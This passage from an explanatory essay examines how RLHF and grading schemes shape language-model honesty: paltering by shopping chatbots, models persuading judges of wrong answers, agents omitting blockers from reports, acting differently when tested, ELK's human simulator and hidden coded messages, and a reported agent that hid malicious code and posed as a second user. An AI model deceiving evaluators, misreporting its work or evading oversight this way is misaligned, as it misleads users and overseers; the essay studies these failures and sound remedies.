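Here f is the share of statements that the model claims are true, μ₁ is its average belief in those statements, μ₀ is its average belief in the statements it claims are false, and σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs. r is a correlation between belief and claim. Suppose a model gives two statements a 90% chance of being true and two others a 10% chance. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one likely and one unlikely statement and denies the other two, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it asserts only the two unlikely statements, r is −1 and the index is 0 again, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do.

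After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The trained models were much more likely than before to make claims that they rated as improbable in the multiple-choice test. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF changed the models' commitment to reporting the truth more than their grasp of it.

A multiple-choice answer is only indirect evidence of what a model represents, because training can alter that answer too. The index also rises when a model says yes more often. In the example above, a model that asserts both likely statements and one unlikely one has an index of 0.42, although it has made only one false claim. The strongest evidence that the models hadn't merely lost track of the facts comes from the cases where the assistant's table showed that the feature was absent. In those cases, Llama 3 still told customers that the feature was present 68% of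 the time.

Training also made paltering, which means saying something true in order to mislead, 57.8 percentage points more common in the shopping task. Its estimated harm to customers, based on what they chose to buy, nearly doubled. Yet more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating.

The effects were much smaller outside the shopping scenarios. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios involving other kinds of assistant, paltering rose by 7.9 points, and on political questions it rose by 4.1 points. Human raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance about which replies were misleading in these ways, although the language model that labelled the replies usually matched the majority. The models were small even for 2025, and they were instructed to act as customer service chatbots for a large shopping company, a role that may itself encourage salesmanship. The experiment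 compares models before and after training, but it doesn't compare training by customers who can see the features with training by customers who can't. The results therefore fit Lang and colleagues' theory but don't isolate the effect of hiding the evidence.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

Wen and colleagues tested how well real people catch a model's mistakes. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote programs to solve competition problems. For the passage questions, the researchers used a task-specific reward model trained on people's assessments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people checking programs in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple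 tests on average.

Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about a passage, with three minutes per answer and access to the full passage. Ten students judged programs; they had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their answers more often and accepted more of the wrong ones.

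| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and its invented evidence was often irrelevant. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The model's programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. In one case, a program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from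 before RLHF had passed 58.3% of the full set, but the judge easily found its error.

The judges tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. On the passage questions, they used the full three minutes both times. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which is several times more than most people can read in that time.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and people accepted far fewer of their wrong answers than they did from models trained with ordinary RLHF. On the passage questions, this training rewarded only the choice of answer, and the models' arguments remained so unconvincing that judges often said they were unsure. This suggests that the RLHF models learned to be persuasive when wrong because their rewards were imperfect, not because reinforcement learning in general has that effect.

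### What the models had been shown

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) ran this study's code, intending to build on it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the passage questions. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

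The code turned out to cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough information to answer the questions. For 86% to 88% of the questions, its answer was no. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so it could do the task well enough to make this judgement. The model in training usually had to guess, and it could reliably improve only its argument.

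The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument it was scoring. Without the passage, it could reward a plausible quotation but couldn't check whether the quotation was real. Chandna and colleagues say the original paper doesn't mention this, but an appendix to that paper lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. The same list also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so readers could easily have missed the difference.

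Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training result in the setting with the general reward model, where the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then made several changes. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also had the policy explain its reasoning before choosing an answer. Their instructions asked the reward model to assess whether the answer was correct, and marked which quotations really appeared in the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (Their training curve shows a rise from 36% to 70%. The model was still learning the required format at the start, and some of its early answers were incomplete.)

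To find out how much of the improvement came from the passage, the researchers gave the policy the shortened passages again and removed the passage from the reward model's input, but kept the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the large gain required access to the passage.

However, accuracy did not fall as it had in the original setup. Chandna and colleagues defined reward hacking as a rise in reward accompanied by a fall in accuracy, and by that definition it disappeared even without the passage. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but this test doesn't support that. The change of model or of prompt must also have mattered, and they didn't test the two separately. Their definition is also stricter than one based on Wen and colleagues' main finding, which was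 that approval rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not rerun the setting with the task-specific reward model, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, although that reward model also lacked the passage. For programming, they examined the inputs but did not retrain the model. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Each full run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, which limited how many variations they could try.

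Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose. Real judges with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, and some earlier experiments also used judges who couldn't read the whole text. They added that common training software shortens long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length documents. Chandna and colleagues answered that judges in the earlier experiments had other ways to assess the arguments. They also pointed out that the original paper presented its training as standard practice, but a developer who noticed these problems would normally fix them.

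The reply is more persuasive about limiting what the judge sees than about limiting what the policy, the model being trained, sees. A developer who wants to imitate a hurried judge can withhold the passage from the reward model and still give all of it to the policy. A policy that gets only a shortened passage can't learn to answer correctly, however good its judge is. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute that this study shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

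### How access to evidence changes what training rewards

Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem explains why accuracy stayed near 50% when neither model had the relevant text. A policy that is guessing can argue about equally well for the right answer and the wrong one. If the reward model can't tell which answer is right, the reward doesn't covary with accuracy, so optimising it doesn't change accuracy. The arguments can still become more convincing, because some are better written than others.

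When both models had the passage, the right answer became easier to defend with real quotations, which the reward model could recognise. Training for approval then raised accuracy by 23 points. The judge was a reward model rather than a person, and the passage could settle the questions. Still, this is a clear case in which preference-based training improved accuracy once the judge had the evidence.

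Neither version of the experiment tested the situation that Lang and colleagues analyse, in which only the model has the evidence. The shopping task comes closer, since the customer can't see the feature table that the assistant reads. Such situations may be more common in practice, because chatbots can search the web, read long documents and run programs faster than a person can follow.

Judges also need enough time to use the evidence they are given. Wen and colleagues' human judges had the whole passage, but they still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers after the model was trained. The criticism of the training setup does not change that observation, but it does make it harder to say how often ordinary training would produce a model that argues so convincingly.

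But judges don't need to check every answer to discourage invention. Suppose an invented quotation adds 1 point to an answer's score if nobody checks it and subtracts 4 points if somebody does. If judges check a share c of answers, inventing a quotation changes the score by (1 − c) − 4c = 1 − 5c points on average. Invention therefore raises the average score if they check fewer than 20% of answers and lowers it if they check more. This assumes that every check catches the invention and that the model can't tell which answers the judges will check. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest combining many cheap judgements based on partial evidence with a smaller number based on all of it.

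### Agents that leave out what went wrong

Judges face the same problem when an agent reports on its own work, because the report may be all they read. OpenAI described a problem of this kind in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, when it released the two models in November 2026. The models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

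Such a report, like the answer about the investment fund, can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent can open only four of five sales files, and reports the correct totals for those four without mentioning the fifth. The user would have to look through the agent's record or count the files to notice the problem, which is the sort of work people use agents to avoid.

The reason the omissions increased is unclear, and OpenAI says it is investigating, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Preference-based training could contribute if judges who see only the report prefer one that mentions no problems. But rewards for completing tasks could have the same effect without any human preference. The new models also use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, and an agent that writes shorter reports may leave out obstacles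 along with other details. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, so the models can often report an obstacle when told to.

The tests may not show how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI designs them to bring out known kinds of misbehaviour, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that frequently showed a related behaviour, which OpenAI calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

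## Would perfect feedback be enough?

In the failures described so far, the reward was faulty because judges preferred a falsehood, judges couldn't see the evidence, or the reward model copied their judgments badly. Suppose instead that a developer asks only questions the judges can settle and gives them as long as they need, so that every label is correct. The trained model could still have learned to predict the judges' verdicts rather than to report what it represents as true. Either way, it would give the same answers in training, but the answers would differ later on questions the judges would get wrong.

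### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded. They use "latent knowledge" to mean facts that a model represents but people cannot observe. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and traps too complicated for the owner to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system chooses actions that lead to footage they like.

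The owner wants the diamond to be safe, but people can judge only the camera footage. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it to the lens, the footage looks as good as if the system had stopped the thief. Yet the predictor must represent the trick in some form to predict that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a second output to the same network, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

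The reporter needs training too. People can't label the hard cases reliably, so the developer trains it on easy ones, such as those in which a much weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The developer hopes the reporter will then answer truthfully in hard cases as well.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator looks up what the predictor represents and puts it into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

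| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | It is there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No | Yes |
| The thief covers the lens clumsily and takes it | It is gone | No | No | Yes |
| The thief fakes the footage perfectly and takes it | It is there | No | Yes | No |

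If the developer has 10,000 correctly labelled cases, both reporters get all of them right and have the same loss. Another 10,000 would not separate them. If people were fooled in even one case and labelled it wrongly, the human simulator would have the lower loss, because it would reproduce their mistake while the direct translator's correct answer would be marked wrong. Perfect labels remove that advantage, but they don't favour the direct translator.

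More varied examples usually help when a model has learned the wrong rule. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a hypothetical model trained to deny that breaking a mirror brings bad luck and that stepping on a crack breaks your mother's back. The model might learn to reply "Nothing; anyone who says otherwise is just superstitious" to every question, including one about putting a fork in an electrical socket. Adding the fork question to the training data fixes this. But an example can distinguish a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, from a human simulator, which reports what people would believe, only if people believe something false about it. Those people also supply the labels, so the label for that example would be false too.

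### A remedy and its counterexample

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training methods that would reliably produce the direct translator. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but none of the money was for a complete solution. A proposal earned a prize if it survived all the counterexamples ARC had already published.

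One family of proposals would add a reward for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state even when the footage stays the same. For example, the footage could be identical whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera. The direct translator would answer differently in these two situations, but the human simulator would have to give the same answer because it considers only what a person could see. The developer could apply this reward without knowing which situation was real.

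The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random. Suppose a person who watched the footage would think there was a 95% chance that the diamond was safe and a 5% chance that someone had hacked the camera. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers, and answer "safe" 95% of the time and "stolen" 5% of the time. Its answers then depend on the internal state, as the extra reward requires, but not on where the diamond is. On the easy training cases, the person is certain, so the reporter still gives the correct label every time.

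Some entrants tried to rule this out by requiring the answers to be useful. A second AI would use the reporter's answers to perform some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter would get a higher reward if the second AI did well. Random answers would be little help. But the reporter could send the second AI coded messages, for example through its choice of phrasing or its answers to questions that people can't check. Restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent makes such a code harder to create. ARC replied that some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon, are so unconnected to the others that a reporter could still hide a message in its answers about them.

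These counterexamples don't show that a real model would behave this way. ARC looks for a method that works even in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if it can conceive of one failure. It says one of its own counterexamples may not be computationally feasible. Some of the rejected methods might therefore work quite well in practice.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They used causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A diagram contains facts about the world, an agent's decisions, and a reward. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides, and arrows into the reward show what the reward depends on.

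In one of their examples, an agent has to say whether a piece of code is correct. The true answer is Y, the agent's answer is D, and the verdict of the engineer who evaluates it is E. The reward is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. The truth affects the reward only through the engineer's verdict, so there is no arrow from Y to the reward. The engineer is honest and always gives a best guess based on the available evidence.

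The agent has its own model of the world, which may differ from the real one. Writing P_A for the probabilities in that model, an answer y to a question about Y is honest if

P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | what the agent observes) for every other possible value y′.

An honest answer is defined as the agent's best guess. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time is still honest when they are wrong. The definition does not depend on how confident the agent is. If a weather model gives a 40% chance of sun, a 35% chance of cloud and a 25% chance of fog, a flat statement that it is sunny counts as honest. But it is not accurate in the sense used here, because it sounds far more certain than the evidence allows.

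Rewarding true answers gives the agent a reason to be honest, because it expects its best guess to earn the most reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Problems arise when the evaluator makes mistakes.

The effect of errors in training feedback depends on whether the agent can predict them. An engineer who mislabels 5% of programs at random still rewards the true answer 95% of the time, so honest answers still earn the most reward. If the same engineer overlooks a particular kind of bug 80% of the time, calling a program with that bug correct earns an average reward of 0.8, and reporting the bug earns 0.2. Friedl and colleagues prove that under errors of this kind, every agent that maximises its reward simulates the evaluator. They use the term "evaluation simulator" rather than "human simulator"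 because the evaluator may be a machine.

Their main theorem covers the case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. It has two conditions:

- The evaluator makes mistakes in some situation outside the training data.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that perform perfectly on the training data, meaning that, for all the developer knows, it could produce any of them.

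Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers are best for both goals there. An agent that has an accurate model of the world and always tries to match the verdict therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent method may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator errs, this agent repeats the error even though its own model assigns a higher probability to the true answer, which makes it dishonest by definition.

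### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out certainty under its two conditions but doesn't give the probability of either outcome. "May produce" could mean a 90% chance of an evaluation simulator or a one-in-a-million chance.

According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based method that "depends only on agent behaviour" can provide certainty, but the theorem applies only if the method is also indifferent. In real training, a model's architecture, its pretraining and the algorithm that adjusts its parameters all make some rules easier to learn than others, even when the rules fit the training data equally well. Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developer knows, so the theorem would no longer apply to a developer who could show that training favours the honest rule.

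A similar theorem would apply to almost anything a model learns from examples. A model that adds four-digit numbers perfectly might have learned a rule that fails on five digits, and even a perfect record on four-digit sums does not rule this out. The developer can check by testing five-digit sums. Honesty is harder to test because the rival rule, giving answers the evaluator accepts, fails exactly where the evaluator fails, so the same evaluator cannot detect the failure.

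A better-informed evaluator can give more accurate feedback. Astral Codex Ten describes a strategy that Christiano and colleagues considered, in which a skilled operator runs the vault and sometimes stages thefts that fool everyone watching. The operator knows what happened and labels the cases correctly, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer gives wrong answers in training and loses reward. But the reporter could simulate the operator instead, and it would then fail to report any trick that the operator would never think of. This leaves fewer and stranger cases in which the reporter could be wrong. That may be a large improvement for a chatbot developer, but it doesn't meet ARC's standard of a method that works in the worst case.

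The setting is also simpler than a conversation. Every question is about the value of one variable, and the people and the agent divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues thus leave out a mismatch between human and agent concepts, which Christiano and colleagues regard as a central difficulty. For the results about capable agents' beliefs and about predictable errors, Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent makes a single decision, that its best choice depends on the facts, and that its answer does not change the facts it describes. The last assumption would fail if, for instance, users acted on a chatbot's forecast and so helped it come true. The main theorem doesn't need these extra assumptions, because it requires only that a capable simulator could exist.

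This problem can arise even when judges aren't asked which answer they prefer. The labels in the vault are statements of fact, and Friedl and colleagues give a reward of 1 for an answer marked correct. Suppose a program marks a model's answers to history questions against an encyclopaedia. The model could learn to report what happened or to repeat the encyclopaedia's account, and both would earn the same marks if every entry used in training is right. The problem disappears only if the evaluator is right about every question the model will face, as a proof checker is about whether a formal proof follows its rules.

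With perfect feedback, the most accurate answer to a training question also scores best, so acceptability and accuracy don't conflict on those questions. But the chatbot may still answer other questions inaccurately. This risk comes from learning from a limited evaluator, and training on correctness has the same risk.

### Which rule is easier to learn?

Training may favour the direct translator. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first, and the direct translator seems simpler. In the vault, the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so the direct translator only has to read off the result, while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning from the footage.

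But the translation may be complicated. Astral Codex Ten relays an example in which the predictor represents the world as individual atoms. To find the diamond, the direct translator would have to locate its atoms one by one and recognise that they form a diamond, which may be harder than working out what a person would think. A penalty for complexity would then select the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues call the atom example unrealistic, but they think other mismatches between a model's concepts and ours could have the same effect.

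Simulation may take particularly little extra computation in a language model. Pretraining teaches a chatbot to predict what people write, which depends on what they believe. The chatbot may therefore already represent both the common view of a question and the evidence on it, in which case either rule would require little further computation. Simplicity alone does not determine which rule the model learns.

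Some experiments suggest that models end up between the two rules. Harris and colleagues describe work from 2023 in which Collin Burns and other researchers trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. A strong model that only simulated its teacher would have repeated all of the teacher's mistakes. The strong models avoided some of them but not all, and they did better when the researchers first gave them unsupervised training related to the task. Training evidently favored some correct answers over the labels that contradicted them. However, these experiments did not test training with perfect labels, because the teachers made mistakes. Harris and colleagues think that a strong model is most likely to copy systematic mistakes, such as a habit of rewarding agreement.

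Christiano has since become more pessimistic about what training produces. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported for Forbes Australia on lectures that Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026 at the invitation of the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field paraphrases both researchers as saying that RLHF is a temporary fix because it gives a model an incentive to get a high score and does not teach it to help people. Hinton added that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. The introduction to the published lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), summarises Christiano's position more strongly, saying that current methods produce models that "want high scores" and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more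 cleverly.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was "not obvious" which reporter training would find. The newer claim is that models have learned to pursue the score. The evidence Field reports includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a person blocked it, the agent hid what it had done and created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. The incident shows that an agent can deceive people to complete a task, but not how the same model answers factual questions or what it would have learned from perfect feedback.

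Cheating can raise a score only if the grader can be fooled, and perfect feedback would rule that out. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*, a summary of an interview from the same month, that Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Christiano also told reporters before the lectures that RLHF "will probably break down at some point" (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*).

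### Reading the answer inside the model

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developer cannot read the agent's beliefs, so the theorem does not apply to a developer who could. Such a developer could reward honest answers directly, including on questions where nobody knows the truth.

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it processes a statement. If h is the list of those numbers, the simplest probe calculates

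P(true) = sigmoid(w · h + b),

where w gives each number a weight and b is a constant. A developer can choose w and b so that the probe gives high values to statements known to be true and low values to statements known to be false. Harris and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Azaria and Mitchell, which found that such internal signals can predict whether a claim is true even when the model's text is misleading.

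*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns and three colleagues, used no labels. The method looks for weights that make a probe give opposite values to a statement and its negation, as a probe measuring truth should. Harris and colleagues count this among the evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they express it reliably.

But common belief, like truth, gives opposite values to "Einstein failed mathematics at school" and "Einstein did not fail mathematics at school". Labels don't remove the ambiguity if they come only from questions that people answer correctly, because a probe for truth and a probe for common belief fit those labels equally well. The vault's reporter has the same problem, even though it has full access to the predictor's internal state.

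A probe has an advantage over the reporter because it is too simple to reproduce a person's reasoning by itself, so it can match human verdicts only if the model has already computed them. A developer can use popular myths to test whether a probe is doing this. If a probe fitted to ordinary facts marks the Einstein story as false in a model that has learned the correct history, it isn't just measuring common belief. It might still be measuring what experts believe, which can't be detected using myths that experts have already debunked.

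Newer methods produce more than a single number. Friedl and colleagues point to activation oracles, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced in 2025. These are language models trained to explain the internal numbers of other models. An oracle can express far more than a probe, but it can also more easily produce a plausible, false explanation, and developers can check its explanations only where the facts are known. Friedl and colleagues call for tests on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden knowledge, so that the researchers know what a successful method should find.

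Using a probe as a reward brings back a risk that Evans and colleagues described in *Truthful AI*. Training can satisfy a check on a model's beliefs by changing the beliefs. Training could also change how the model represents its beliefs, so that the probe misreads them. A probe used only to monitor the finished model doesn't create this pressure.

### Telling the model how good its judge is

Harris and colleagues take another approach, evaluation-conditioned training, which needs no access to the model's internals. Each training prompt describes the evaluator who will score the answer. These evaluators vary in strength, so the model can learn how the best-scoring answer depends on the description. After training, the developer describes a stronger evaluator than any described in training. If the model has learned to simulate evaluators, it should now simulate one who makes no mistakes and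 would therefore approve only true answers.

They tested this with deliberately flawed feedback. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. About half of the users' answers were wrong. The reward depended on the evaluator's "suggestibility", s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training:

| User's answer | Reward for "You are correct" | Reward for "You are incorrect" |
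|---|---|---|
| Right | the larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

The prompt gave the suggestibility as a percentage, with 100% standing for s = 1.5, so the values in training ranged from 33% to 100%. In the final test, Harris and colleagues set the percentage to 0%. They compared this method with two others: ordinary training with no description, and training with shuffled descriptions, which carried no information. They ran each version nine times.

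| | Wrongly told the user "correct" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The first column gives shares of all answers, so the model accepted about 95% of the wrong sums before training. Evaluation-conditioned training reduced this to a little over 40% on average, but the nine runs differed widely. In six, the model learned to follow the description closely, and in the other three it remained sycophantic.

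The rewards explain much of the contrast. When the user is wrong, "You are incorrect" gets a reward of 1 and "You are correct" gets s, which also averages 1. Without a description, the model gains nothing on average from correcting the user, so there was little reason for its sycophancy to fall. With a description, it can learn that correcting a mistake gets a higher reward whenever the suggestibility is below 67%. The accurate answer therefore got the higher reward in half of the training range, and in the test at 0% the model had to continue a pattern it had already seen. This is easier than becoming honest on questions where every available evaluator would reward the same falsehood.

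The other experiment tested political balance. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on responses written from four editorial viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative, and named the viewpoint in each prompt. They then asked for responses suited to an unbiased evaluator, a description that had never appeared in training. On 1,350 new pairs of prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 64.8% of the response pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions and 49.4% after training with shuffled descriptions. The model scored 82.0% before fine-tuning, so evaluation-conditioned training avoided a little under half of the drop. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the training responses, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style.

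Friedl and colleagues' theorem suggests how the method could fail. The rules "satisfy the evaluator described" and "satisfy the real evaluator who usually goes with such descriptions" can fit the training data equally well. A model that learned the second rule might treat a description of a perfect judge as a reference to the best judge the developer actually has. Harris and colleagues discuss this objection and, though uncertain, expect a model to take the description at face value to some extent, because it will often be the best information available about the evaluator. They accept that a developer may describe an evaluator's weaknesses wrongly, but reply that it is easier to describe the flaws in feedback than to give feedback without flaws.

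The arithmetic experiment also relied on known answers, which a developer in the vault example would not have. During training, Harris and colleagues tested the model every 50 steps at a suggestibility of 17%, lower than any in the training data, and used the results to choose which version to keep. Without known answers, a developer could not use this test to tell the six successful runs from the three failures.

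## Does grading against known answers remove the conflict?

When a question has a known answer, a developer can leave out approval by replacing the reward model's score in the RLHF objective with a verifiable reward, typically 1 if the answer passes a program's check and 0 if it fails. A right answer then always scores one point more than a wrong one, so training would correct the Einstein myth even if every annotator believed it.

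*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the tasks that suit this method: mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, games, and factual questions that can be checked against a database. A checking program takes very little computing power and gives the same answer the same score every time. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, the check is also hard to game as long as passing it means reaching the goal. If the tests are few and weak, for example, code can pass them and still fail on other inputs.

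Grading against known answers removes judges' preference for agreement from the score, and Wen and colleagues' models became more accurate when they were rewarded for correctness instead of approval. But an accurate answer must also be no more confident than the evidence allows, and a pass-or-fail check does not measure confidence.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading against known answers rewards bluffing. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average if it gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Guessing has the higher average score even at 1% confidence, so abstaining is never the best response. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it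 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

When a model is unsure of the answer, a flat guess scores best, but the most accurate response is to admit doubt. This conflict doesn't come from human preferences. However, the grading rule doesn't favour false confidence as such. A program that reads only the final answer ignores the caveat in "probably 30 September, but I'm not sure" and gives it the same mark as "30 September".

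Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower limit on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can only memorise. A well-calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear just once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some questions have no knowable answer, but that a model can still avoid falsehoods by abstaining.

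A penalty for mistakes changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, a guess at 30% confidence is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, an answer is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. In general, with confidence p and a penalty of λ, answering beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) · λ > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ).

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the developer sets λ = t / (1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

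They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question, as some school exams do. They mainly criticize benchmarks. Of ten popular ones they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may score it below a partly invented answer. A developer who picks the model that scores best on such tests favors models that guess, whatever reward the training used. They repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

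### Rewarding honest probabilities

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used this rule to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. They drew a random threshold for each problem and stated it in the prompt. The model abstained more as training went on, but it hardly adjusted to the stated threshold.

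They then had the model state its confidence, q, along with each answer, and averaged the rule over every threshold from 0 to 1. First they rescaled the rewards, so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged. If the model counts as answering whenever q is at least t, the average reward is

2qv − q² = v − (q − v)²,

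where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness. The second subtracts the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome.

Suppose an answer has a true chance c of being right, and the model states a probability q. Its average reward is 2qc − q², which is highest when q equals c. At c = 30%, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, whereas claiming certainty earns −0.4. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this proper, because an honest probability earns the best average score. The model still gains by finding better answers, because the best average reward, c², rises with c.

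Damani, Puri and colleagues had already trained models on correctness plus a proper scoring rule in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Some such combinations reward deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the scoring rule is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 30% chance of being right then scores −0.31 on average, even if the model states its confidence honestly, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0. The Brier rule avoids this problem because the honest attempt scores 0.09 on average and the absurd answer still scores 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

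Wu and colleagues tested their model on 100 very hard competition problems. They measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual success.

| Training | Problems solved | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 29.1% | 0.632 |
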